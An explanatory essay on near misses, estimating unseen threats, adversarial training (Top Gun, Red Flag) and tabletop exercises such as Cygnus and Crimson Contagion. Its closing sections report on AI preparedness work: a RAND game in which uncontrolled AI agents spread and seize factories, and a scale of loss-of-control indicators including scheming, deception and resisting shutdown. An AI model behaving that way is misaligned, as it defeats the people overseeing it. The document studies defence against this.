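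Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people take as evidence that they can withstand a disaster, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may conclude that the city can withstand hurricanes. They are less likely to conclude this if they learn details of the damage it almost caused. Dillon thinks these details change how bad people expect a disaster to be more than how likely they think it is. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) also found that optimism plays a role. People who heard about a harmless near miss became more optimistic and took fewer precautions than people who heard about none, though their general willingness to take risks stayed the same.

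Describing how close a near miss came to causing harm can remove the false reassurance it gives, but there is less evidence that this makes people more careful than if they had never heard of the event. Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research after California's Loma Prieta earthquake, in which residents who had escaped serious damage tended to expect little harm from the aftershocks. Some studies of farmers found more caution after a close call, and others found less.

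Most of these experiments also tested individuals, while organisations decide in groups. Dillon says researchers still need to study groups in which some members found a near miss reassuring and others found it alarming. *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), on a study led by Peter Madsen, reports that US airlines learn well from accidents but ignore too many near misses. It also cites research showing that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. Even an industry with good systems for reporting near misses cannot investigate that many errors in depth, so it has to choose which ones to study.

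Defenders, including those overseeing AI, can interpret a near miss better by asking what prevented the harm. If a safeguard stopped the attack as its designers intended, the event is some evidence that the safeguard works, but if the attack stopped for an unrelated reason, the event is a warning, however small the damage. Hospitals that escaped WannaCry because a researcher found the kill switch gained no evidence that their own security worked.

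### Estimating what has not been seen

A defender who cannot predict a new threat may still be able to estimate how often new kinds will appear. The Good–Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind as the share of recorded incidents that were the only one of their kind. If a defender has recorded 40 incidents and 18 were the only one of their kind, that chance is about 18/40, or 45%.

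To see why, remove one of the 40 incidents and ask whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 39. It would have been new only if it was one of a kind, which is true for 18 of the 40. The algebra follows the same reasoning. If a kind of incident has probability p, the chance that it appears exactly once in n incidents is

n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of incidents whose kind appears only once. Dividing by n gives the sum of p × (1 − p)^(n−1), where p is the chance that an incident is of a given kind and (1 − p)^(n−1) is the chance that none of the other n − 1 incidents is of that kind. The sum is therefore the average chance that the next incident is of a new kind after n − 1 incidents, which is nearly the same as the chance after n.

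With 40 incidents the estimate is rough. If another five kinds had occurred twice each, the usual margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way. The estimate depends on how the defender sorts incidents. An analyst who puts every deceptive email in one category will find fewer unique incidents than one who separates them by the story used. The rule also doesn't measure how harmful the new kind will be.

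A more serious problem is that the rule assumes each incident is an independent draw from the same fixed set of probabilities. An opponent who chooses methods can break that assumption. Suppose an attacker uses one method 40 times because it keeps working. No method appears exactly once in the record, so the estimated chance that the next incident will involve a new method is zero. The defender then blocks the method, and the attacker switches to a new one even though the estimate is still zero. If an attacker deliberately avoids every method the defender has seen, the true chance of a new method is 100%, whatever is in the record.

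Even without an opponent, no formula for estimating the chance of unseen kinds of events works in every case. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) studied the "missing mass", the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared. They judged estimates by relative error, because for rare events a small absolute error can be a large mistake. In one of their examples, 100 incidents have all been of the same kind, and the chance of a different kind might be one in 10,000 or one in a million. Either chance would produce that record at least 99% of the time, so the record barely helps to distinguish them, though one risk is 100 times the other.

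Mossel and Ohannessian proved that more data does not solve this in general, even if the probabilities stay fixed. For any method of estimating the missing mass, the total probability of the kinds not yet seen, there is some fixed set of probabilities for which the relative error does not converge to zero, however many observations accumulate. They constructed sets in which each pair of kinds is half as likely as the pair before, but the two members of a pair can share their probability in either of two ways. Two such sets can produce identical records while their missing masses differ by 40%, so any estimate based on the record must be wrong for at least one of them. The proof guarantees only that a very small error remains with a very small probability, so it rules out a universal method but does not show that estimates are usually poor.

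The Good–Turing rule works well when rare kinds are individually unlikely but common as a group, as with words in a language. It fails when the probabilities fall quickly, as in Mossel and Ohannessian's construction. In some of those cases, a defender who knows the form of the distribution can still estimate the missing mass. For example, if each kind is less likely than the previous one by a constant factor, the defender only has to estimate that factor. But incident counts alone cannot show that the threat follows such a pattern, so the defender has to know something about how new threats arise.

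## Does practice against a simulated opponent prepare people for the real one?

Adversarial simulation is practice against a person, team or system that plays the adversary and adapts to the defender. It helps only if it transfers, meaning that what people learn in one setting improves their performance in another. The best-known evidence of transfer comes from the air war over North Vietnam. The US Navy and Air Force both relied on the F-4 Phantom fighter, but only the Navy changed its training in time to affect the results.

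### Top Gun

Between 1965 and 1968, American aircraft shot down 118 North Vietnamese MiGs (Soviet-built fighters) for 55 losses. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) contrasts this 2.1-to-1 ratio with the Air Force's ratios in the Korean War, which were 4.7 to 1 in the first part and 13.9 to 1 in the second. The North Vietnamese were also learning. In 1967, their ground controllers began guiding MiG-21s, their most advanced fighters, in low behind American formations. The pilots then climbed, made a single high-speed pass and left. From August 1967 to February 1968, MiG-21s shot down 18 American aircraft, and American fighters shot down five MiG-21s.

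The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam at the end of October 1968, which gave both services more than three years to respond. The Air Force decided that its problems were mainly technical. It added a gun to the Phantom, tried new missiles and, in 1972, opened a warning centre. Its crews kept practising against aircraft like their own, under strict safety limits.

The Navy had asked Captain Frank Ault to investigate everything from missile factories to pilot preparation. Watts (2008), in *US Combat Training, Operational Art, and Strategic Competence*, reports that the Ault Report made 242 recommendations, one of which led the Navy to set up a school of air combat, known as Top Gun, in late 1968. Students spent 75 hours in the classroom and 45 in the air, where they fought experienced combat pilots flying small aircraft that performed much like MiGs. These instructors told students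 to rely on the heat-seeking Sidewinder missile and avoid the radar-guided Sparrow. By mid-1972 more than 200 graduates had returned to their squadrons and were passing on what they had learned.

From January 1972 to January 1973, Navy Phantoms shot down 24 MiGs and lost two aircraft to them, a ratio of 12 to 1. The Air Force shot down 48 and lost 24, a ratio of 2 to 1. If both services had faced the same odds in every fight, and the fights had been independent, a gap this large in the Navy's favour would have occurred by chance only about 1% of the time.

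Watts also compares the Navy with its own earlier record. In the last 13 months of the earlier campaign, Navy Phantoms shot down three MiGs and lost six aircraft, so their ratio later improved 24-fold. Watts considers this as close to a controlled experiment as combat provides and gives Top Gun most of the credit. But the size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting point. Navy fighters of all types shot down nine MiGs for six losses in those 13 months, which makes the improvement eightfold. Up to July 1966 the Navy had shot down nine for three losses, which makes it fourfold. The Navy ordered the Ault inquiry during an unusually bad spell, so some recovery was likely whatever the Navy did.

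### What else differed between the services

The two services differed in much more than training:

| | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| Training against MiG-like aircraft | From 1969 | From October 1972 |
| Missile behind most kills in 1972 | Sidewinder (23 of 24) | Sparrow (30 of 48) |
| Radar warning of MiGs | Good, from ships offshore | Patchy until August 1972 |
| Usual route | In from the sea to coastal targets | Overland from Thailand |
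| Crews | Returned for several tours | Went home after a year or 100 missions |

An article in HistoryNet by a former intelligence analyst argues that radar warning mattered most. In 81% of the American aircraft that MiGs shot down, the crew did not know about the attack or noticed it too late to defend themselves. The Air Force's wartime study, Project Red Baron, reached a similar conclusion. Torch's *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report* notes that crews who were shot down rarely saw the enemy aircraft. Skill in dogfighting is little help to crews who do not know they are under attack.

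The Air Force's results improved once it had better warning. Its new centre, Teaball, combined radar with intercepted enemy radio traffic and told pilots where the MiGs were. After it opened, the Air Force shot down 26 MiGs and lost six aircraft, a ratio of about 4 to 1. Subtracting those figures from the year's totals gives about 22 MiGs shot down and 18 aircraft lost before it opened, or 1.2 to 1. Hankins (2013) concludes that Teaball improved American results more than Top Gun did, although he judges the Navy's training effective too.

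The Navy's ratio was therefore six times the Air Force's over the whole year, but only about three times the ratio the Air Force achieved with Teaball. Warning may account for a factor of two, and training, missiles, routes and the crews' experience together for the remaining factor of three. The gap may have been even smaller. HistoryNet reports that Air Force patrols sent specifically to fight MiGs shot down 15 for one loss after Teaball opened, compared with 8.7 to 1 for similar Navy patrols in the Top Gun years. However, two more losses would have cut the Air Force's ratio to 5 to 1.

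Missiles could explain much of what remains. The Navy's latest Sidewinder scored 23 kills from 50 shots, while the Air Force's own new version scored four from 31 attempted launches. At the Air Force's rate, the Navy would have shot down seven or eight MiGs instead of 24, for a ratio of just under 4 to 1. But a missile's success also depends on the pilot's position when he fires, which Top Gun taught, and the records don't separate the effect of the missile from the effect of the training.

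Better radar is a poor explanation for the Navy's improvement over its own earlier record, because its ships received it in early 1967, before the worst months. The enemy's choices are harder to rule out. On 10 May 1972 the North Vietnamese challenged the Navy directly and lost eight aircraft, seven of them ageing MiG-17s. The Navy won a third of that year's victories that day, in the kind of fight its pilots had practised.

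Top Gun probably made a substantial difference, though the 12-to-1 kill ratio greatly overstates what training alone achieved. Air Force crews interviewed after the war said training was the main reason for the Navy's better ratio, and Navy pilots described their encounters with MiGs as "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good".

### Red Flag and the first ten missions

The Air Force soon adopted the Navy's approach on a larger scale. Major Richard Suter, a veteran of 232 combat missions, knew of studies showing that most losses came in a pilot's first ten combat missions, so he proposed an exercise realistic enough for pilots to fly those ten in safety. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red Flag* (2000) describes the first exercise, which began in Nevada on 29 November 1975 and involved 37 aircraft and 552 flights.

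In Red Flag, visiting crews attack airfields, missile sites and tanks on a huge range. The defenders simulate missiles, guns and radar jamming, and specially trained "aggressor" pilots copy the enemy's tactics. Unlike people in a discussion-based exercise, the crews have to carry out their plans and can then replay the mission to see what went wrong. The realism was dangerous, and about eight aircraft crashed in the first two years. Suter had argued that such losses were justified because the training would prevent greater losses in war.

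Suter's argument depends on pilots becoming safer because they learn. But the average risk would also fall if the least able pilots were shot down first. Suppose 1,000 pilots go to war and none of them improves. Half have a 10% chance of being shot down on each mission, and half have a 1% chance.

1. On the first mission the average risk is 5.5%.
2. After ten missions, about 174 of the weaker pilots remain (500 × 0.9^10) and about 452 of the stronger ones (500 × 0.99^10).
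3. The weaker pilots are now 28% of the force instead of 50%, so the average risk on the next mission is about 3.5%.

The force loses 373 pilots in the first ten missions and 157 in the next ten, even though each pilot's risk never changes. Ten practice missions would therefore have saved nobody, although someone looking only at the totals might conclude that ten missions of experience had made the survivors much safer.

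Real combat records are ambiguous in the same way. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Theory of aces*, studied 2,894 German fighter pilots of the First World War, counting only fights that ended in a credited victory or a defeat. Pilots lost 25% of their first such fights and 7% of their fifth. Simkin and Roychowdhury show that fixed differences in skill alone could produce this drop. They think learning also contributed, but that nobody can determine how much.

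Milikam and Frick (1970), in *Analysis of Air-to-Air Combat Data and the Effect of Pilot Learning*, reached a similar conclusion for the US Air Force before Red Flag existed. They discuss H. Weiss's finding that a pilot's risk of dying fell roughly twentyfold over his first five decisive fights. Weiss doubted that anyone could learn so fast and attributed the fall to the survival of the fittest. Milikam and Frick suspected that both learning and selection contributed. They suggested testing for learning in simulated combat, where pilots who lose can fly again, so the average can't improve just because weak pilots drop out.

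*The Ace Paradox* (MacKay, Strong and Wood, 2026) concludes that the top pilots of the Second World War learned their skill rather than being born with it. Germany kept its best pilots in combat and replaced its losses with poorly trained novices, who rarely survived long enough to become experts. The Allies regularly moved their best pilots into teaching. In the paper's mathematical model, a force that moves too few experts into teaching eventually has none left, while one that moves enough becomes stable and is made up mostly of experts. Top Gun's use of combat veterans as instructors fits this result.

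If selection explains most of the early losses, Red Flag could still help by identifying weak pilots before a war. Its effect on losses is hard to establish. Byrnes, in *Red Flag*, an Air Force article, reports that the service lost about 1,737 aircraft in combat in Vietnam and about 43 between the first Red Flag and the time of writing, and gives the exercise much of the credit. But these counts don't adjust for how many missions the Air Force flew, how strong its enemies were or how much its aircraft and radar had improved. MiGs shot down only 64 of the Air Force's aircraft in Vietnam, so most of the drop has little to do with dogfighting. Suter had foreseen the difficulty, saying that the results might never be measured (quoted in Rusing, 1980, *Prepare the Fighter Force*).

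### A missile test that misled

Practice can also make people overconfident if it leaves out what makes the real task hard. Before the Vietnam War, operational tests predicted that the Sparrow missile would hit its target 71% of the time, and earlier development tests had produced kill rates of 80% to 90%. From 1965 to 1968, American crews fired about 330 Sparrows and shot down about 27 aircraft, a success rate of just over 8%.

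In the tests, Angevine explains, nearly all the targets were drones flying high and straight, and many carried equipment that made them easier for radar to see. Technicians stored and maintained the test missiles carefully. In the fleet, Watts reports, sailors handled missiles like ordinary bombs, and the missiles went through repeated carrier launches and hard landings before anyone fired them. The rules of engagement also required pilots to identify an aircraft by eye before shooting, so they fought tightly turning fighters at close range, using a missile designed to hit bombers.

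Poor reliability alone does not explain the gap. In 1972, two-thirds of the Sparrows that crews fired malfunctioned. If the other third had hit at the rate expected from the tests, the overall success rate would have been about 24%, well above anything the missile achieved in the war. An improved "dogfight" version had a success rate of only 12%. The rest of the shortfall probably came from targets manoeuvring and crews firing at the wrong range or angle.

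In making their prediction, the testers had also disregarded missile failures, blaming them on poor maintenance or badly run tests. But pilots would face poor maintenance and crew errors when they used the missile for real, so those failures were some of the most useful evidence the tests produced.

Combat results did not correct everyone's beliefs either. The Navy had recognised by 1968 that the Sparrow was unreliable, but in 1972 a senior Air Force general still reported that his crews thought it better than the Sidewinder. After promising tests, again run under highly controlled conditions, the Air Force rushed its new Sidewinder into service that summer, and the missile scored four kills in 31 attempts.

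### Evidence from hospitals and offices

Experiments outside the armed forces can isolate the effect of practice better, because researchers can assign people to training at random. They usually report an effect size, the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained groups, measured in standard deviations. With an effect size of 0.67, the average trained person does better than about 75% of untrained people.

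Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that average effect for debriefs in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), which combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants. A debrief is a structured review of what people meant to happen, what did happen, and why. The benefit was similar for teams and individuals, and in simulated and real settings. A larger analysis by Keiser and Arthur in 2021 found an average effect of 0.79. These are large effects for something as simple as a conversation, though in many of the studies people repeated similar tasks soon afterwards.

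Medicine has the most evidence on simulation. Cook and colleagues (2011), in *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education*, combined 609 studies of training on mannequins, virtual patients and similar equipment. Compared with no training, simulation had these average effects:

| Outcome | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.20 |
| Skill during a test | 1.09 to 1.18 |
| Behaviour with real patients | About 0.8 |
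| Results for patients | 0.50 |

The benefit was smaller when measured in patients than in the classroom, but a worthwhile part of it transferred. Comparing simulation with no teaching overstates the benefit of simulation, because almost any teaching is better than none, and later work by the same group found smaller advantages over other teaching methods. The results are also better evidence for practising a procedure than for practising against an opponent, because a patient's body does not study the surgeon and change in response.

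Many organisations train staff against a simulated attacker by sending them fake phishing emails and showing a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this on more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. Over eight months, they sent ten fake campaigns and randomly assigned employees to different kinds of training or to none. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only about 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's.

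Whether people fell for an email depended far more on its content than on their training. About 2% of recipients fell for a message asking them to update a password, while 31% fell for one about a change to the holiday policy. In an earlier 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at another company, Lain and colleagues (2022) found that giving a similar lesson to employees who clicked did not make them more resistant and may have made them more vulnerable.

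Lack of attention is one likely reason. In the healthcare trial, most people spent a minute or less on the lesson, and many closed it immediately. People who completed an interactive version did better later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. A lesson about one email may also not help much with the next, because the sender can change the story. A fixed check, such as the phone call that would have exposed the Arup fraud, may work better than teaching everyone to spot each new trick.

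### What helps practice transfer

A realistic opponent appears to matter most. Air Force crews also practised dogfighting before and during the war, but against aircraft that flew like their own, and most had never met anything like a MiG until they were in combat. The simulated opponent has to react like the real one as well as look like it. Missile testers who used drones flying straight and level learned nothing about a pilot trying to escape.

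Measured results keep people from explaining away their failures. The services built ranges that recorded every aircraft's movements, so crews no longer had to argue from memory about who had shot whom. The Navy's first such range opened in autumn 1972, too late to affect the war, so Top Gun's wartime graduates trained without it. Their instructors were already trying to make debriefs more objective, though. Research on debriefs supports reviewing results soon after each attempt, while people can still connect what they did with what happened.

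The phishing trials had convincing emails, measured results and immediate feedback, but the training still achieved little. These features do not guarantee that people will apply what they practised to real attacks if the training lasts a minute and takes almost no effort. Top Gun's course, by contrast, took 120 hours. Nobody has tested its components separately, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement.

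Top Gun's instructors also knew what to imitate. The school opened more than three years after the first fights with MiGs, and American pilots had already learned much of this through combat losses. Defenders who simulate an opponent they have not yet met, such as an AI adversary, lack that advantage. Even a well-understood opponent can change. After their losses on 10 May 1972, the North Vietnamese largely withdrew their MiG-17s and went back to ambushes with MiG-21s, mostly against the Air Force. Its crews needed earlier warning more than they needed better dogfighting.

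## Do tabletop exercises change what governments and companies do?

Ministers and chief executives cannot spend 120 hours fighting an imitation enemy, as Top Gun's students did. They usually practise in tabletop exercises, where they talk through their decisions in an invented crisis without actually sending ambulances or disconnecting computers.

### How a tabletop exercise works

The organisers write a scenario and give each participant a role, often the person's own job. A facilitator describes the opening situation and asks participants what they would do. At set times the facilitator adds new information, which planners call an "inject", such as a hospital running out of beds or a journalist ringing about a leaked document. Notetakers record the decisions and the gaps. Afterwards the organisers hold a debrief and write a report, which ought to make someone responsible for each problem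 and set a deadline for fixing it.

Talking through a scenario is enough to show that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, that nobody has the legal power to close a site, or that a plan relies on an office that shut years ago. It shows little about skill or speed. A player who says "we isolate the data centre" completes that step in five seconds, even if nobody on her staff knows how to do it.

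Larger exercises test a little more. In a command post or functional exercise, people work from their usual desks and contact one another in real time, but they don't send out ambulances or other resources. The British and American pandemic exercises of 2016 and 2019 were of this kind, and their organisers prepared for them with tabletop exercises.

### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004 about 300 emergency officials met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise, and its contractor estimated that such a storm would kill about 60,000 people. The officials drafted plans for rescue, shelter and medical care, but left much of the transport planning for later.

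A US Senate committee found in 2006 that FEMA then postponed most of the follow-up workshops planned for early 2005, saying it lacked the money. The workshop on transport took place in late July. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans on 29 August and killed about 1,800 people along the Gulf coast.

Louisiana used some of Pam's plans, including one for medical triage sites on university campuses. But the most visible failure was in the part of the plan that officials had postponed. Tens of thousands of people were stranded at the Superdome and the convention centre, and buses did not arrive in large numbers until about three days after the storm.

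The evacuation by car before the storm went much better, and more than a million people left. Much of that success was due to Hurricane Ivan, which threatened New Orleans in September 2004 and then turned away. Residents had spent hours in traffic jams, so the state redesigned its plan for using both sides of the motorways for outbound traffic. The near miss led to changes in the road plan faster than the exercise led to changes in the bus plan, perhaps because so many voters had sat in the traffic.

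### Exercise Cygnus

Britain's Exercise Cygnus rehearsed an influenza pandemic, but it exposed weaknesses that mattered in the coronavirus pandemic of 2020. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) describes a three-day exercise in October 2016 with more than 950 people from government departments, the NHS, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, the groups of public services that plan for emergencies in each area. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Ministers and officials met four times as COBR, the government's crisis committee.

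Public Health England concluded that the country's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed. Other arrangements were only habits, known to staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and that memory was fading. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could look after them.

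The format hid other problems. Because the scenario began in week seven, nobody practised stopping the outbreak. The exercise also had no rolling news coverage, and participants discussed mass burials and rationing hospital care with little evidence about how the public would react.

Public Health England listed 22 lessons. By June 2020, officials counted eight as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress, according to a government progress table published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). In October 2020, a minister told Parliament that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and "acted on each" (Parallel Parliament, 2020). Both accounts can be true, because starting work on a lesson counts as acting on it.

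Even the figure of eight overstates the progress made. Officials marked the lessons on rationing care and expanding hospital capacity as complete after writing two internal briefing papers, although the NHS was still drafting the guidance that hospitals would need. At a pace of eight lessons in 44 months, the other 14 would have taken more than six years.

The clearest success was a draft law to relax various rules in a pandemic, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* explains why so much of the rest stalled. A cabinet-level committee discussed Cygnus in February 2017, and officials set up a board that was meant to finish its work by early 2018. The committee never met again. The board was already behind schedule when officials turned to planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union, and it held no meetings between November 2018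 and November 2019. (Ministers told the Inquiry that the no-deal work also helped in 2020, because it left the government with about 15,000 extra staff.)

A smaller exercise came closer to the real threat and had even less effect. In February 2016, participants in Exercise Alice imagined an outbreak of MERS in England and asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before. They agreed 12 actions, including a plan for expanding testing, a paper on South Korea's experience and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department was responsible for assigning each action an owner but did not. It never produced the paper on South Korea. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that a fuller understanding of Asian responses might have led it to start building testing systems earlier.

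The Inquiry recommended that British governments hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six. The first big test was Exercise Pegasus, which involved thousands of people. Live participation ended on 5 November 2025, according to *Disease Control*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Dalton, 2025). In its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, the UK government draws on the early findings but promises the full report only for winter 2026, about a year after live participation ended. The government could argue that the exercise was not over, because it had planned a further phase on recovery for 2026. The new strategy also replaces the 2011 influenza plan, which Public Health England had suggested reviewing in 2017.

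### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had much less time to act on its own exercise. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a four-day exercise in August 2019 that involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists carried a new bird flu out of China, and planners expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

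HHS found that it was supposed to lead the response but had no mechanism for giving tasks to other departments. It also lacked the more than $10 billion it would need immediately for vaccines and supplies. American factories could not make enough masks, syringes or drugs, and imports would not fill the gap because every other country would be buying too. Participants were also confused about basic matters, such as which channel a state should use to request supplies.

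The senior official in charge signed the covering letter on 9 December 2019, six weeks before the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case. HuffPost, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. Officials had time in those six weeks to start settling who was in charge, though not to build mask factories.

Several of the predicted problems occurred. HHS led the response at first, and FEMA took over coordination in mid-March. Congress passed its first emergency package, worth $8.3 billion, early that month. Hospitals ran short of masks. One finding was too pessimistic. HHS had thought FEMA's disaster fund would probably be unavailable, because the law did not define a pandemic as a major disaster, but the president approved major disaster declarations for every state.

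### How good is the evidence?

These three exercises are famous because disasters followed them. An exercise that led someone to fix a problem would attract little attention, so the famous cases probably make exercises look less useful than they are.

Skryabina and colleagues' 2017 scoping review of exercises for health emergencies mapped the available studies without combining them into one estimate. Participants commonly reported that they knew more and felt more confident afterwards, but the studies relied heavily on those self-reports, and there was little evidence about how people performed in a later emergency. In a subsequent study by Skryabina and colleagues, hospital staff who had treated victims of terrorist attacks felt better prepared if they had taken part in exercises. However, staff may remember their training more favourably after a response that went well.

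This is weaker evidence than the trials of medical simulation or the studies of debriefs, which often measured performance. It supports the claim that exercises teach individuals something, but whether they change institutions is harder to study because there are so few institutions. The Inquiry heard that only eight of 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus. If researchers scored all 42 on their performance in 2020 and compared the eight with the rest, the benefit would have to be at least about 1.1 standard deviations for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is larger than the average effect of debriefs. The forums that took part may also have been better organised to begin with.

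Tracking what happens to each recommendation is a more practical test. It can show that nobody acted on the recommendations, although it cannot show that an exercise saved lives.

### Exercises about AI

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a four-hour tabletop exercise about a security incident in a system that used AI. More than 50 people attended, including staff from Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. A CISA official told Axios that the exercise helped the agency and the companies learn whom to contact at each other's offices. This is a modest gain, but defenders in 1988 lost many hours because they had no telephone list.

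CISA held a second exercise that September, and the exercises led to a playbook, published in January 2025, that sets out what information companies can share about an AI security incident and what CISA will do with it. Sharing remained voluntary. In his blog post *Thoughts*, Lucas praises the CISA exercise but calls "information sharing" too broad a problem. He would rather ask what each party lacks and what would give it a reason to take part. Counting the incidents that companies report through the playbook would show whether they use it.

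The research organisation RAND has rehearsed a more extreme case in a two-hour game called "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it. The players acted as members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security, and the facilitator acted as the national security adviser.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents are spreading through computer networks worldwide and have begun taking over factories.

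The response players wanted depended on whom they blamed, and the options conflicted. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilise forces to deter it from further action, for example around Taiwan. If an AI was acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread. A wrong guess in the first turn could ruin the response in the second. Players looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. They also wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, backup systems for essential services and a private channel to China set up in advance.

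The findings are best read as a list of questions that informed people would ask. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts and only 17 were current or former government officials, and one of the four groups had only one official. The game also let players order a shutdown without finding out whether anyone could carry it out, which several players doubted.

Smith and colleagues do not assign their findings to any agency or describe a way of tracking them. Their next step is to run the game again, perhaps giving players some of the capabilities that earlier groups requested. Comparing the runs could show whether faster attribution, for example, changes what players decide, which a single large exercise like Cygnus cannot show. RAND runs enough games to make such comparisons. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and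 colleagues, 2026) reports on ten of RAND's exercises, in which 119 participants faced an accidentally released virus that an AI had designed.

Serving officials played a larger part in the European exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT to launch cyberattacks. The government had funded FlowGPT's developer, and the cabinet could put pressure on it. In the second turn, an equally capable rival model appeared that anyone could download, and the cabinet lost that leverage.

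The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because no one had agreed on a threshold in advance. They also had to rely on the developer's account of what its model could do. Their priorities included agreed thresholds, independent experts who could evaluate models, and a review of how exposed essential services were to AI-enabled attacks. RAND published these priorities in July 2026, so it is too early to judge what the three governments will do with them, but each is specific enough to check in a year.

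### When does an AI incident become an emergency?

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had identified the missing threshold a year earlier. It found no clear point at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach among the companies' safety frameworks. It recommended that developers write procedures for escalating a problem and practise them regularly, and that governments consider making companies report incidents.

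*Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes a tabletop exercise in Washington in which players representing US agencies and China received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual," one participant said afterwards. The institute, which organised the exercise, followed up this main finding itself. It used its exercises to inform its research on loss of control, which includes a proposed scale.

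Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that only looked right in training, and gradual drift in behaviour. The warning level depends on where and how often these appear:

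| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that form a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls and corrections no longer work, with large-scale harm that is hard to contain |

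By these definitions, the world had probably reached at least Level 2 when the paper appeared in February 2026, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the indicators had already shown up in real use as well as in experiments. Some incidents would be hard to classify. If a model under test broke into an outside company's network, one official could call it a test result and another a real-world incident. A government that tied emergency powers to the scale would need to settle such cases beforehand, and a tabletop exercise is a cheap way to find them.

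### Are exercises theatre?

The sociologist Lee Clarke argued in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that organisations facing dangers they cannot control often produce "fantasy documents", plans that mainly serve to reassure people. Exercises can serve the same purpose. Matt Hancock, the British health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that he had found it "reassuring" to learn about Cygnus and the board set up to act on it. The board went a year without meeting during his first 18 months in the job. The Inquiry concluded that exercises and their reports had become "an end in themselves".

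Another sign of theatre is that exercises keep finding the same weaknesses. The Inquiry found that testing, tracing, isolation, border controls and spare capacity in health and social care came up repeatedly in exercises between 2003 and 2016. According to City AM's *Government ‘did not act on warnings’ from pre-Covid pandemic simulations, says audit*, the National Audit Office found that exercises in 2007 and 2016 had both shown how difficult mass homeworking would be, and that government plans still did not address it. Once officials know about a weakness, finding it again in another exercise adds little and takes up the time of people who could be fixing it.

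The Inquiry still recommended more exercises. It accepted that they are expensive, may prepare people for the wrong crisis and may distract ministers from urgent work, but judged that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. It also proposed that outside experts act as a red team while officials plan an exercise. A red team could have asked in 2016 what would happen if the next pandemic was not influenza.

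The record supports the Inquiry's view, with qualifications. Public Health England stated plainly that the country was unprepared, so Cygnus itself did not give false comfort. Hancock took comfort from the existence of a board, and could have tested that reassurance by asking when the board last met. Exercises also produced some things that people used in real emergencies, such as Louisiana's triage sites and the draft of the Coronavirus Act, both of which were finished or nearly finished beforehand. The failures were mostly in work that officials had postponed or never assigned.

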